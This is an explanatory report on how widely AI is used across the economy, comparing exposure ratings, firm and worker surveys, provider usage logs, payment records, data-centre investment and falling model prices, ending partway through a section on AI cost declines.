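Other studies suggest that the instructions are a large part of the problem. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), Tomei and Klein Teeselink had three models rate how easily AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The models scored tasks on eight scales, such as how easily someone could check the result. Their occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 between models. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job ads, tested fourteen models and found an agreement score of 0.81 out of 1 for exposure to language models.

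But agreement between models doesn't make their ratings correct. Tomei and Klein Teeselink automatically gave a score of zero to the 44% of tasks that require a body. Much of the agreement between their models could therefore come from telling desk work from manual work, which is easy. Rai (2026) similarly argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 ratings are largely a relabeled measure of how much mental work a job involves.

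The ratings therefore support the claim that AI has broad potential better than they support any particular percentage. Even by the lowest of the three newer estimates, AI could substantially speed up about 14% of the tasks in the average job. But that average could mean a little exposure in most occupations or a lot in a few, and only the first would suggest that AI could become pervasive.

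## What surveys of firms and workers show

Surveys record whether firms and workers use AI, which task ratings cannot show. Estimates for late 2025 and the first half of 2026 range from 18% of American firms to nearly nine in ten organisations worldwide. Most of the difference comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted as use. People in every major sector now use AI, but most use it lightly, and firms in information, finance and professional services are well ahead of the others.

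### Why the estimates differ so much

The largest of the regular surveys is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In the winter of 2025–26, the bureau added questions about AI, and about 117,000 businesses responded. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes their answers and finds that 18% of firms had used AI in at least one business function.

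*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census survey with two others from late 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of working-age adults, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions executives, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce.

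*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combined the Atlanta survey with similar ones in the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Of nearly 6,000 firms, 69% used AI. The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead, and its *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026. The highest figure comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

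| Survey | Date | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | US businesses of all sizes | The business used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms; 32% weighted by employment |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Nov 2025 | US workers | The worker uses generative AI for the job | 41% of workers |
| Gallup | Aug 2026 | US employees | The employee uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% of employees |
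| Yotzov and colleagues | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Executives in four countries | The firm currently uses AI | 69% of firms |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Nov 2025 | US executives | The firm uses any of seven types of AI technology | 78% weighted by employment |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | The organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% of respondents |

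Part of the gap depends on whether results are weighted by the number of firms or the number of workers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers, while firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the Census results up to early October 2026 for each size of firm. The adoption rate was 41% for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% for those with fewer than 50. These rates give an overall adoption rate of about 23% when weighted by the number of firms of each size. They give about 34% when weighted by the number of workers, which is roughly the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

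In the winter data, weighting by employment raised the Census figure from 18% to 32%, closing only 14 points of its original 60-point gap with the Atlanta survey's 78%. This suggests that question wording and the choice of respondent matter at least as much as differences in sampling and in the unit of measurement, which Allen thinks are probably the main reason for the gaps between surveys.

The Census Bureau asks a single yes-or-no question about "Artificial Intelligence". The Atlanta survey lists seven kinds of technology, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and text generation, so an executive who doesn't think of a factory robot as AI may still tick the box. An older Census survey also used a list. McElheran, Li and colleagues report in *AI Adoption in America* that fewer than 6% of firms used any of five AI-related technologies in 2018. Five years later, 3.7% answered yes to the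 single question. Firms are unlikely to have given up AI in between, so at least some of the difference must come from the questions.

McElheran and colleagues' figure also rises to just over 18% when weighted by employment. Comparing that with the unweighted 18% for the winter of 2025–26 would wrongly suggest that AI had not spread in seven years.

Survey results also depend on who answers. About one in ten Census respondents say they do not know whether their business uses AI, and others may not know what their colleagues do. Bonney and colleagues found that firms accounting for 41% of employment reported that their workers used AI for work tasks. But in the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they personally used generative AI. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used it, which is implausible. The surveys cover slightly different populations,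 since the Census survey leaves out government workers, but the more likely explanation is that many firms do not know or do not report how their staff use chatbots.

Pressure to give the expected answer could make estimates of AI use too low or too high. Allen suggests that employees may have hidden their use of chatbots when companies were still worried about security, and that executives may now feel pressure to say they are using AI to become more efficient.

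Adoption rates also depend on how recent or frequent use must be to count. In November 2025, 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it in the previous week and 12% had used it every day. Gallup found a similar gap in August 2026, with 53% reporting use at least a few times a year and 16% reporting daily use. In both surveys, counting only daily users cuts the adoption rate by about 70%.

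McKinsey's figure is high for several of these reasons. Thirty-six per cent of its respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and an organisation counts as a user if a single function uses AI. Larger organisations are more likely to qualify simply because they have more workers. If each worker had a 5% chance of using AI, independently of the others, a firm with five workers would have a 23% chance of including at least one user, and a firm with fifty would have a 92% chance. McKinsey's result is useful evidence that AI use is now normal somewhere within large organisations, but it is little evidence about the average business. Payment records provide a different measure. More than half of the businesses they cover were paying for AI in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

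Even those who publish the figures sometimes confuse the share of firms with the share of workers. Gallup found that 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI, but its page on the survey also describes this as 49% of organisations. The share of organisations is probably much lower, because large organisations employ so many people.

### The Census series and its changing question

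The Census series is the best record of how fast AI has spread among American businesses. The bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks, so it reaches each business every twelve weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, and the figure had reached about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In the year to September 2025, the last year of the original question, the adoption rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%.

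Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It chose this narrow wording to leave out minor uses such as drafting emails. It then began to ask about AI "in any of its business functions", and the first result was 17.3%. At the earlier pace of growth, adoption would have risen by less than a percentage point in the weeks between the two versions, so nearly all of the jump of about seven points came from the new question.

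The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, this time for political reasons. In September, the White House had issued Executive Order 14434, which promoted the term "super intelligence". From 19 October, the bureau asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also replaced the examples of technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with examples of uses, such as data analysis, marketing, coding and customer service.

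So far, the change does not seem to have had much effect. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by a healthcare consultancy, gives the results by the last day of the period that each survey covers:

| Period ending | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 8 February 2026 | 17.5% |
| 3 May 2026 | 19.5% |
| 9 August 2026 | 22.4% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
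| 18 October 2026 (new wording) | 24.2% |
| 1 November 2026 (new wording) | 25.0% |

Each survey receives about 20,000 responses, so chance alone could produce a fall from 24.6% to 24.2%. A small effect could still have gone undetected. The unfamiliar term may have put some businesses off, while the more practical examples may have reminded others of tools they use.

Businesses have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption of AI. In the winter of 2025–26, they expected the rate to reach 22% within six months, and it passed that level in early August 2026. Observers who read a trend into a few months of data have done worse. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which the adoption rate among large companies appeared to fall from about 14% to 12%. By the following October, about 41% of large companies said they used AI. Much of that difference came from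 a broader survey question, but the rate had also risen from about 30% since February under the same wording.

The low response rate is a more persistent weakness. Only about 10% of businesses responded during the winter when the survey included extra questions. The survey would overestimate AI adoption if firms interested in AI were more likely to respond, and underestimate it if the busiest and most modern firms ignored the survey. A large number of responses does not correct either bias.

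### How much firms do with it

Most firms that use AI use it in only a few parts of the business. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of them used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions covered by the Census Bureau's extra questions. Sales and marketing was the most common function (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common. The list also included customer service and legal compliance.

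The range of tasks is also narrow. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% said they used it to write or edit, and about half to search for information. Tabarrok reports that only 13% cited coding, which gets much of the attention in the technology industry. That is not surprising, since most firms do not write software.

Few firms have reorganised to use AI. In a Census Bureau survey, 64% of adopters said they had changed nothing in order to use it. Fifteen per cent had trained existing staff, 15% had developed new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. Factory owners had to make similar complementary investments before electric motors paid off. The low figures may mean that firms are at an early stage, or that a chatbot is useful without any reorganisation.

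Firms that used AI in more functions and tasks reported better commercial performance. This doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because successful firms have more money and time for new tools. Effects on employment were rare. Only 2% of firms said that AI had led them to reduce staff, and 66% of firms using AI relied on it only to help employees with existing tasks.

Yotzov and colleagues found similarly light use among executives. More than two thirds of them used AI in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. About nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees in the United States expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

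Executives are likely to know whether their firm has bought an AI system, but less likely to know how it has affected productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. An executive whose staff save half an hour a week may not notice any change in sales, so an answer of "no effect" may mean that the effect was too small for the executive to notice. McKinsey's respondents were more positive, and 37% credited AI with some increase in operating profit, but they came disproportionately from large organisations.

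Small and medium-sized firms also lagged behind large ones in every European country studied in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), although average adoption in Europe rose between 2021 and 2025. *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms* (Tilo, 2026) reports that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, use AI mainly to analyse and generate text. In the UK, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) draws on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. It covers the share of staff who use AI, how often they use it and how much the business spends on it, which a simple adoption rate does not measure.

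### What workers report

Gallup has asked the same questions about frequency for several years, so its results show whether workers are using AI more intensively. The figures for August 2025 come from Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*:

| Share of US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 32% |
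| Daily | 10% | 16% |

The share of employees who use AI at all grew by less than a fifth in a year, while the share who use it daily grew by more than half. Much of the recent growth has therefore come from existing users using it more often. Still, 84% of employees do not use AI daily, and almost half use it at work less than a few times a year or never.

Employees are more positive about AI's effects than the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. Both answers can be accurate, because a worker may finish a report sooner without the firm selling any more, and the saved time may go into better work, other tasks or a longer break. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees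 Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

The Real-Time Population Survey also covers use outside work. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) puts overall use at 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64, up 10 percentage points in twelve months. That implies about 45% a year earlier, but the same economists first published a figure of 39.4% for August 2024. The difference suggests that even a careful national survey can be off by several percentage points.

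### Did AI spread faster than the personal computer?

Bick, Blandin and Deming used the 39.4% figure in a widely known comparison of AI with the internet and personal computers. Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) reported that only 20% of Americans used the internet two years after its launch, and 20% used personal computers after three years. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* adds that the internet took about five years, and personal computers about twelve, to reach rates similar to AI's. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim in the *International AI Safety Report* and estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

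The comparison dates each technology from its first mass-market product. For generative AI, that is ChatGPT, released in November 2022. For computers, it is the IBM PC, released in 1981, three years before the data on computers begin. But Apple and other companies had been selling ready-made home computers since 1977. If the comparison started then, personal computers would have taken seven years to reach 20%, and AI's lead would be larger.

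An earlier starting date for AI has the opposite effect. If the comparison started with the deep learning breakthrough of 2012, the 39.4% adoption rate in 2024 would be the result of twelve years of diffusion, the same as for personal computers. But a comparison that starts in 2012 should also count older forms of AI, such as the voice assistants on smartphones, which would raise the adoption rate. The claim is reasonable for generative AI as a consumer product, but does not extend to AI as a whole.

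A more serious problem is that AI arrived on devices people already had. A personal computer in the early 1980s cost well over a thousand dollars, and early internet users needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. Anyone with a phone or a laptop could open ChatGPT in a browser for free. It spread quickly partly because people had already spent decades buying computers and getting connected. Web search or social media would be a fairer comparison, since they too needed no new equipment.

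Because AI costs little to try, having used it is also weaker evidence of regular use. A household that had paid for a computer probably intended to use it regularly, but someone can ask a chatbot one question without planning to use it again. At work, employers bought the computers and expected staff to use them, and there the same economists found that generative AI had spread about as fast as the personal computer did. Its use had grown faster only when use at home was included.

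Twenty years after their launch, personal computers had reached 66% of people and the internet 75%. Generative AI passed 50% in under three years, so its adoption must slow soon even if it ends up as widespread as either of them. Any further economic effect will depend more on how intensively people use it than on how many do.

### Which sectors use AI

AI use differs far more between sectors than between small and medium-sized firms. Allen gives rates for late 2025 from both the Census survey and the Real-Time Population Survey. The manufacturing figures below follow from the growth rates Allen reports:

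| Sector | Firms using AI | Workers using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Manufacturing | about 12% | about 40% |
| Accommodation and food services | 8% | 21% |

Adoption rates differ greatly between the two columns, but the sectors rank in almost the same order, even though one survey asked businesses and the other asked individuals. This makes the ranking much more reliable than any single adoption rate. Gallup's August 2026 figures also fit the ranking, with daily use at 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries.

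Firm size adds to these differences. Bonney and colleagues found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used AI. About 14% of retail businesses of all sizes did in May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. Sector averages can hide large differences within them. Health care's rate was 27.6% in October 2026, slightly above the national rate, but nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

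It is unclear whether the lagging sectors are catching up. In Allen's comparison of five large industries, the share of workers using generative AI rose by about 14 percentage points in a year in both manufacturing and finance, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Manufacturing had the fastest percentage growth of the five, at 58% compared with about 30% in finance, but it started from a much lower level.

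When the Census Bureau changed its question in 2025 so that it no longer asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, the adoption rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Under the old wording, a law firm that drafted contracts with AI already counted as a user, because its product consists largely of documents, but a manufacturer that used AI only to write advertisements did not. Many manufacturers therefore seem to use AI in the office and not on the factory floor, which fits the low rates that Bonney and colleagues found for production and distribution.

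AI use across occupations is likewise broad but shallow. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did regularly and which they did with generative AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, according to a St. Louis Fed column of the same title about the study (2026). The share of workers using AI was at least half in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of tasks.

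These results also test the exposure scores that economists have used to predict which jobs AI will affect. The scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on which one was used. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Workers with more control over how they did their jobs tended to use it more than predicted. Adoption therefore depends on how employers organise work as well as on what AI can do.

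In these surveys, some firms and a substantial minority of workers use AI even in the sectors that use it least, so it is pervasive in a weak sense. Most sectors do not yet rely on it for much of their work, which would be a stronger standard of pervasiveness. Only information, finance and professional services come close to doing so.

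## What usage records and spending data show

AI providers' logs and companies' payment records show that firms already paying for AI are using much more of it, and for many kinds of office work. But a small group of firms, mostly in technology and finance, accounts for most of the spending. Technology companies appear to spend several times as much on building data centres as businesses do on using AI, so the investment boom is weak evidence that AI has become pervasive.

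### What records add to surveys

People who answer surveys have to remember whether they used AI and decide what counts as using it. A provider's logs contain every message, so researchers can measure how much each customer uses AI and for which tasks. Payment records show how much a firm spends on AI, which indicates how heavily the firm uses it better than a yes-or-no answer does.

Usage logs and payment records both miss some AI use. Logs cover one provider's customers, so a company missing from OpenAI's logs might use a rival's model or no AI at all. The provider also decides what to publish, often employs the researchers, and benefits if its product looks widely useful. Payment records can cover many providers, but they miss free chatbots, employees' personal accounts and AI features inside other software. They also count subscriptions that staff rarely use, as Benaich points out.

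### ChatGPT inside companies

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organisations. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

Customers' use, measured in output tokens (the fragments of words that a model writes), grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of that growth came from organisations that were already customers in June 2025, whose use nearly quadrupled, and the rest came from newer customers. An adoption rate would have missed the growth among existing customers.

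Use accelerated in early 2026 among all customers at once, whether they had joined in 2024 or late 2025. If firms had mainly needed time to learn, the older customers should have accelerated first. A common cause, such as better models or new features, is more likely. That would fit the theory of general-purpose technologies, in which users do more with the core technology as it improves. But a model that writes longer answers would also raise every customer's token count at once, even if no one got more work done.

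The American public companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were much larger than those that did not. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with 424 employees and $210 million for the median non-adopter. Median research spending and median revenue were both about eleven times higher among adopters, so these figures alone do not show that adopters spent a larger share of their revenue on research.

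Comparisons that allow for company size and industry give better evidence. In these, companies that had built up more research spending per employee by 2021 were slightly more likely to adopt AI later. A company with 2.7 times as much of this spending per employee as another was about 0.4 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year. Accumulated spending on sales and administration, a rough measure of investment in how a company is organised, was more strongly linked to adoption. That link was no longer statistically significant when technology companies and other research-heavy sectors were excluded.

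Large companies were more likely to adopt ChatGPT but used it less per employee, possibly because they often buy it for a few departments first.

Chatterji and colleagues examined who used it at 1,764 organisations six months after adoption. Engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users at the average organisation, executives 9%, finance and marketing staff 5% each, and sales staff 4%. Most of the remaining users either had other jobs or had job titles that were missing or unclear. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm.

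The study shows that use extends well beyond technical staff, but not which jobs have the highest adoption rates, because the logs do not show how many people in each job could have used ChatGPT. If engineers made up 11% of users, for example, their adoption rate would be above average if they were 5% of staff but below average if they were 20%.

People also used ChatGPT for a wide range of tasks. In a typical week, more than half of users asked it to help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Many also used it for research, planning, legal questions or financial tasks. The most common tasks were similar in every major industry group. This is good evidence that one product can serve many kinds of office work, although every organisation in the sample had chosen to buy it.

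### Where people use Claude

Anthropic publishes a similar series about its AI model, Claude. The September 2025 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), analysed a million conversations from the Claude website and app, along with traffic from businesses that had built Claude into their software.

Coding and other computing tasks made up 36% of the conversations, compared with 12% for education and 7% for science. The share for business and financial tasks had fallen from 6% to 3% in eight months, though the number of such conversations may still have risen because total use was growing.

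Coding looks far less important in the Census Bureau's survey, where only 13% of firms whose workers used generative AI listed coding as a use. The survey counts each firm once, while people who use Claude all day count for more in the logs. Claude may also attract more programmers than other chatbots. Neither figure is a good estimate of coding's share of all AI use.

To compare places, Appel and colleagues calculated

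usage index = share of Claude use ÷ share of working-age population.

An index of 1 means a place uses Claude in proportion to its population. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.6, compared with 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. India still had the second-largest share of total use, 7.2%, because of its large population. Within the United States, Washington, DC, and Utah had the highest scores, both about 3.8.

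More than half of Claude use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, and countries with higher use had a wider mix of tasks. This may be because programmers adopt AI first and other workers follow. But these figures compare different countries at one point in time, and a country with a large software industry could show the same pattern even if its other industries never caught up.

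Businesses that built Claude into their software mostly handed over whole tasks. Appel and colleagues classed 77% of this use as automation, compared with about half of conversations on the website and app. Part of the gap arises because a program usually sends a request and waits for the result, while a person can discuss it. The classification is approximate because a version of Claude did it. When the researchers repeated it with an older version, the automated share of website and app conversations fell from 49% to 45%.

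### What businesses pay for AI

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, tracks AI spending by more than 85,000 American customers. In September 2026, 55.9% of them paid for an AI product or service, up 12.1 percentage points in a year.

These customers do not represent the whole economy, although the FRED Blog describes the figure as covering "all businesses". Ramp says its customers are larger than most American firms, growing faster and more "tech-forward". In the Census Bureau's survey, about 25% of businesses used AI in early autumn 2026.

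Adjusting for industry would not close the gap. In September 2026, 61% of manufacturers on Ramp paid for AI, about five times the share that reported using it to the Census Bureau in late 2025. Among information companies, Ramp's figure was about twice the Census figure. Firm size does not explain the gap either, since half of Ramp's small businesses paid for AI, roughly twice the adoption rate among small firms in the Census survey. Ramp's customers seem unusual even for their size and industry.

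At September's pace of about 0.6 percentage points a month, the share of businesses using AI would take about six more years to reach 100%, even among Ramp's customers. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* nevertheless describes the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%".

Ramp's data are more useful for showing how unevenly firms spend. Among customers that paid for AI in September, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee per month. The median firm in the top 1% spent $9,568 per employee, about 600 times as much.

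In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's lead economist Kharazian (2026) estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from businesses. Kharazian describes these heavy spenders as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. 许's Chinese news article *AI交易裂缝扩大* cites a lower estimate from the data company YipitData, that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers provided 46% of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier. The article also cites Anthropic's prospectus, which reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of the company's revenue in 2025. The exact share is uncertain, but all these figures suggest that AI companies depend on a small number of customers.

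Spending is just as uneven within firms. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Customer service accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, so the mix can change quickly. AI looks much more general-purpose in data on users than in data on spending. Many kinds of workers use ChatGPT at the companies that Chatterji and colleagues studied, but the Ramp figures suggest that software development accounts for most of the spending.

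Token use can also grow faster than spending. Among customers that track their token use through Ramp, weekly token volume rose by 37% between late September and late October 2026, but spending on tokens rose by only 9% because the average price per token fell by about a fifth. A sevenfold increase in tokens, like the one at ChatGPT Enterprise, may therefore involve a much smaller increase in what customers pay.

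Records can also show when businesses use AI. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. If AI systems worked around the clock without people, Sunday's share would be about 14%. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work. That is plausible, though an automated customer-service system would also use fewer tokens on Sundays if fewer customers wrote in.

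JPMorganChase studied its small-business customers' bank transactions from 2019 to 2025 and found that newer firms were more likely to adopt AI at the outset and increased their use faster. New firms may find AI easier to adopt because they have fewer old procedures to change, but they may also be more likely to work in technology.

### Building AI and using it

The largest sums in the AI boom are for construction and equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, documents a sharp rise in data-centre investment. According to a Chinese news report on the paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), companies announced plans for more than $1 trillion of new American data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. In the paper's middle scenario, data-centre investment reaches an annual rate of more than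 $880 billion, or over 2% of GDP, by the end of 2027.

Planned projects can take years to build, and some are never built. Developers have to wait for grid connections and chips, and the delivery time for some gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five. Actual investment is lower than planned investment but still very large. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had combined capital spending of about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. Their spending is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

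These totals are only a rough measure of AI investment. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that the totals include equipment for other purposes but leave out data centres the companies lease. The national accounts have no separate line for AI. Economists can estimate AI investment by extending the pre-2023 trend and counting everything above it as AI, but this becomes less reliable as other things change.

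Investment on this scale has added less to American output than its size would suggest, because about half of the spending goes to imports. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the effect of higher share prices on spending raised the estimate to 0.6%. Neither estimate includes any gain from using AI.

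A new data centre counts as investment when a company builds it, even if no hospital or bank ever uses it. Pervasiveness depends on how many sectors use AI. Heavy investment shows that technology companies expect high demand, which is some evidence about the future but not about how many sectors rely on AI today.

Revenue is a better measure of use, because someone has to want the service enough to pay for it. Carollo and colleagues find that companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a "noticeable fraction" of the software industry's output. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that businesses will spend $177 billion on AI in 2026, more than four times as much as in 2025. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it benefits if the market looks large.

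Records of AI sellers' revenue show slower growth. Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, tracks nearly 20,000 AI businesses that take payments through Stripe. Their combined revenue rose by 103% in the year to early November 2026, while the median business grew by 41%. The index limits the influence of any one company, so it probably understates growth in a market where a few large companies have been growing fastest.

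Menlo's $177 billion is less than a quarter of what the five technology companies are expected to invest in 2026, so figures for the size of the AI boom mostly describe spending on building the technology. The companies are not necessarily losing the difference, because data centres last for several years, and they also serve consumers and run software unrelated to AI.

### When did the AI era begin?

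Economic historians dated the electricity and computing eras from the year when each technology reached a 1% share in the median sector. For AI, the starting date depends on whether one counts firms, spending or capital.

Counting the firms that use AI gives the earliest date for the start of the era. In late 2025, 8% of firms in accommodation and food services used AI, the lowest rate among the sectors Allen compares, so the median sector had clearly passed 1%. It had probably done so by September 2023, when the national rate was 3.7%. If older machine learning counts, the era may have begun before 2018, when nearly 6% of firms used at least one AI-related technology.

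But the share of firms that use AI is a much easier test to pass than the one historians used for electricity, which was its share of the power that drove machines. If they had counted firms, a factory with steam-driven machines and one electric lamp would have qualified as electrified.

Spending is closer to the original rule. AI made up 5.8% of Ramp customers' non-payroll spending in September 2026, but the heaviest spenders account for much of that. The median paying firm spent $15.70 per employee per month on AI, which reaches 1% of its non-payroll spending only if that spending is no more than $1,570 per employee per month. Many firms spend more than that on rent, materials and equipment.

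As a rough check, Menlo's estimate of $177 billion would be about 0.6% of annual US output (a little over $30 trillion) even if American businesses did all the spending. Spending is concentrated in a few sectors, so the median sector is probably further below 1%. By this measure, the AI era has probably not begun.

Historians used capital to measure the spread of computing, but this measure suits AI badly. Firms in the computing era mostly owned their computers, and a factory that bought electricity from a utility still owned its motors. A hospital that uses AI over the internet, however, may own no AI equipment.

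Suppose an economy has five sectors with $1,000 billion of capital each, and the information sector's capital includes $200 billion of AI data centres. AI is 20% of capital in that sector and zero in the other four, so the median share is zero. But the other four sectors use $80 billion of this equipment through subscriptions, split into $40 billion, $20 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion. If statisticians assigned the equipment to the sectors that use it, AI's share would be about 13% in the information sector and 3.8%, 2.0%, 1.5% and 0.5% in the others. The median would then be 2%, which is high enough to count as the start of the era.

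Historical predictions of when AI will cause a productivity surge depend heavily on whether we count firms or spending. In both earlier eras, productivity surged about 25 years after the 1% date. If the same lag holds, AI's surge would come in about 2043 counting firms, which gives a 1% date of 2018, and after 2051 counting spending.

Better sector data would narrow the range. Ramp publishes adoption rates for seven sectors but reports AI's share of spending only across all its customers. The Census Bureau's regular survey asks firms whether they use AI, but not how much they spend on it. Chatterji and colleagues compare the mix of tasks across industries, but not AI's share of each industry's costs. To apply the rule properly, economists would need to know how much each sector spends on AI, including AI built into other software, and how much data-centre equipment each sector's AI use requires.

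## How fast AI is getting better and cheaper

AI models are improving quickly, and the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on standard tests has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The quality-adjusted price of all models on sale has fallen more slowly, by about 40% a year. But the improvement criterion also requires a technology to keep lowering its users' costs, and most firms spend too little on AI for lower prices alone to save them much.

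### Pricing a unit of quality

Economists usually measure improvement by the price of a unit of quality, because making a better product isn't more efficient if it takes proportionately more resources. Baily and colleagues point out that labour productivity rises only when people can accomplish more at the same input cost. If a company gets better answers from AI by using ten times as much computing power, the AI's test scores rise but the company's productivity may not.

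Price indices differ in how they treat new products. A matched-model index follows each product's price from month to month. A hedonic index estimates how price depends on quality, then tracks the price of a fixed level of quality. Suppose a company sells an AI model for $10 per million tokens, then launches one that is twice as capable for the same $10. The matched-model index does not move, even though the price per unit of capability has halved.

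Economists could measure the quality of computers by characteristics such as clock speed and memory. AI has no agreed unit of quality, so researchers rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. People keep finding new uses for AI, so an old benchmark may no longer resemble the tasks they give it. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that most models answer nearly every question correctly and their scores no longer show which models are better.

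A better score may also come only from using more computing power. In an extreme example from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a single benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But developers began using more computing power per answer at the same time. The one measure of four that showed no acceleration came from a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

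### What the same performance costs

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, quotes a case in which o3 cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents per question. That price drop, about 80-fold a year, is far from typical even of Roodman's data.

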